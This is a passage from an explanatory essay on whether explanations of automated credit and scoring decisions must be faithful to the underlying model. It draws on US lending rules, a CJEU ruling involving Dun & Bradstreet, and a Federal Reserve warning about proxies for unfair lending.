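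### Is faithfulness a fixed minimum?

The American and European rules let the content of an explanation vary but require it to be accurate. The American commentary requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet had sent the customer an excellent score, which didn't fit the refusal. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the CJEU required an explanation of the "actual" profiling. A clear and accurate account of how the company reached that score would not have been enough.

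All four readers in the first table also need accuracy, because they will act on what they read. A workable minimum is that an explanation must be true for the cases and changes its reader will use it for, and must make clear where it stops applying. Requiring complete accuracy would rule out most useful simplifications.

Beyond that, how much error is acceptable depends on the reader. A developer can work with a list of rules that matches the model on 95% of inputs, because they can check any doubtful case by running the model, which Ana can't do.

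The highlights that helped people match documents improved decisions without being faithful to the model. This isn't a counterexample, because the highlights weren't presented as describing the model and so didn't need to be faithful to it. If someone presented them as the model's reasons, they would be misleading, and a developer who believed this would look for faults in the wrong place.

An explanation can also meet the minimum and still be inadequate. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A notice citing poor rental history as the reason for a refusal may be accurate, and it tells the applicant which record to check. But an auditor would also need to know whether rental history was standing in for race,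 which no explanation of a single refusal can show.
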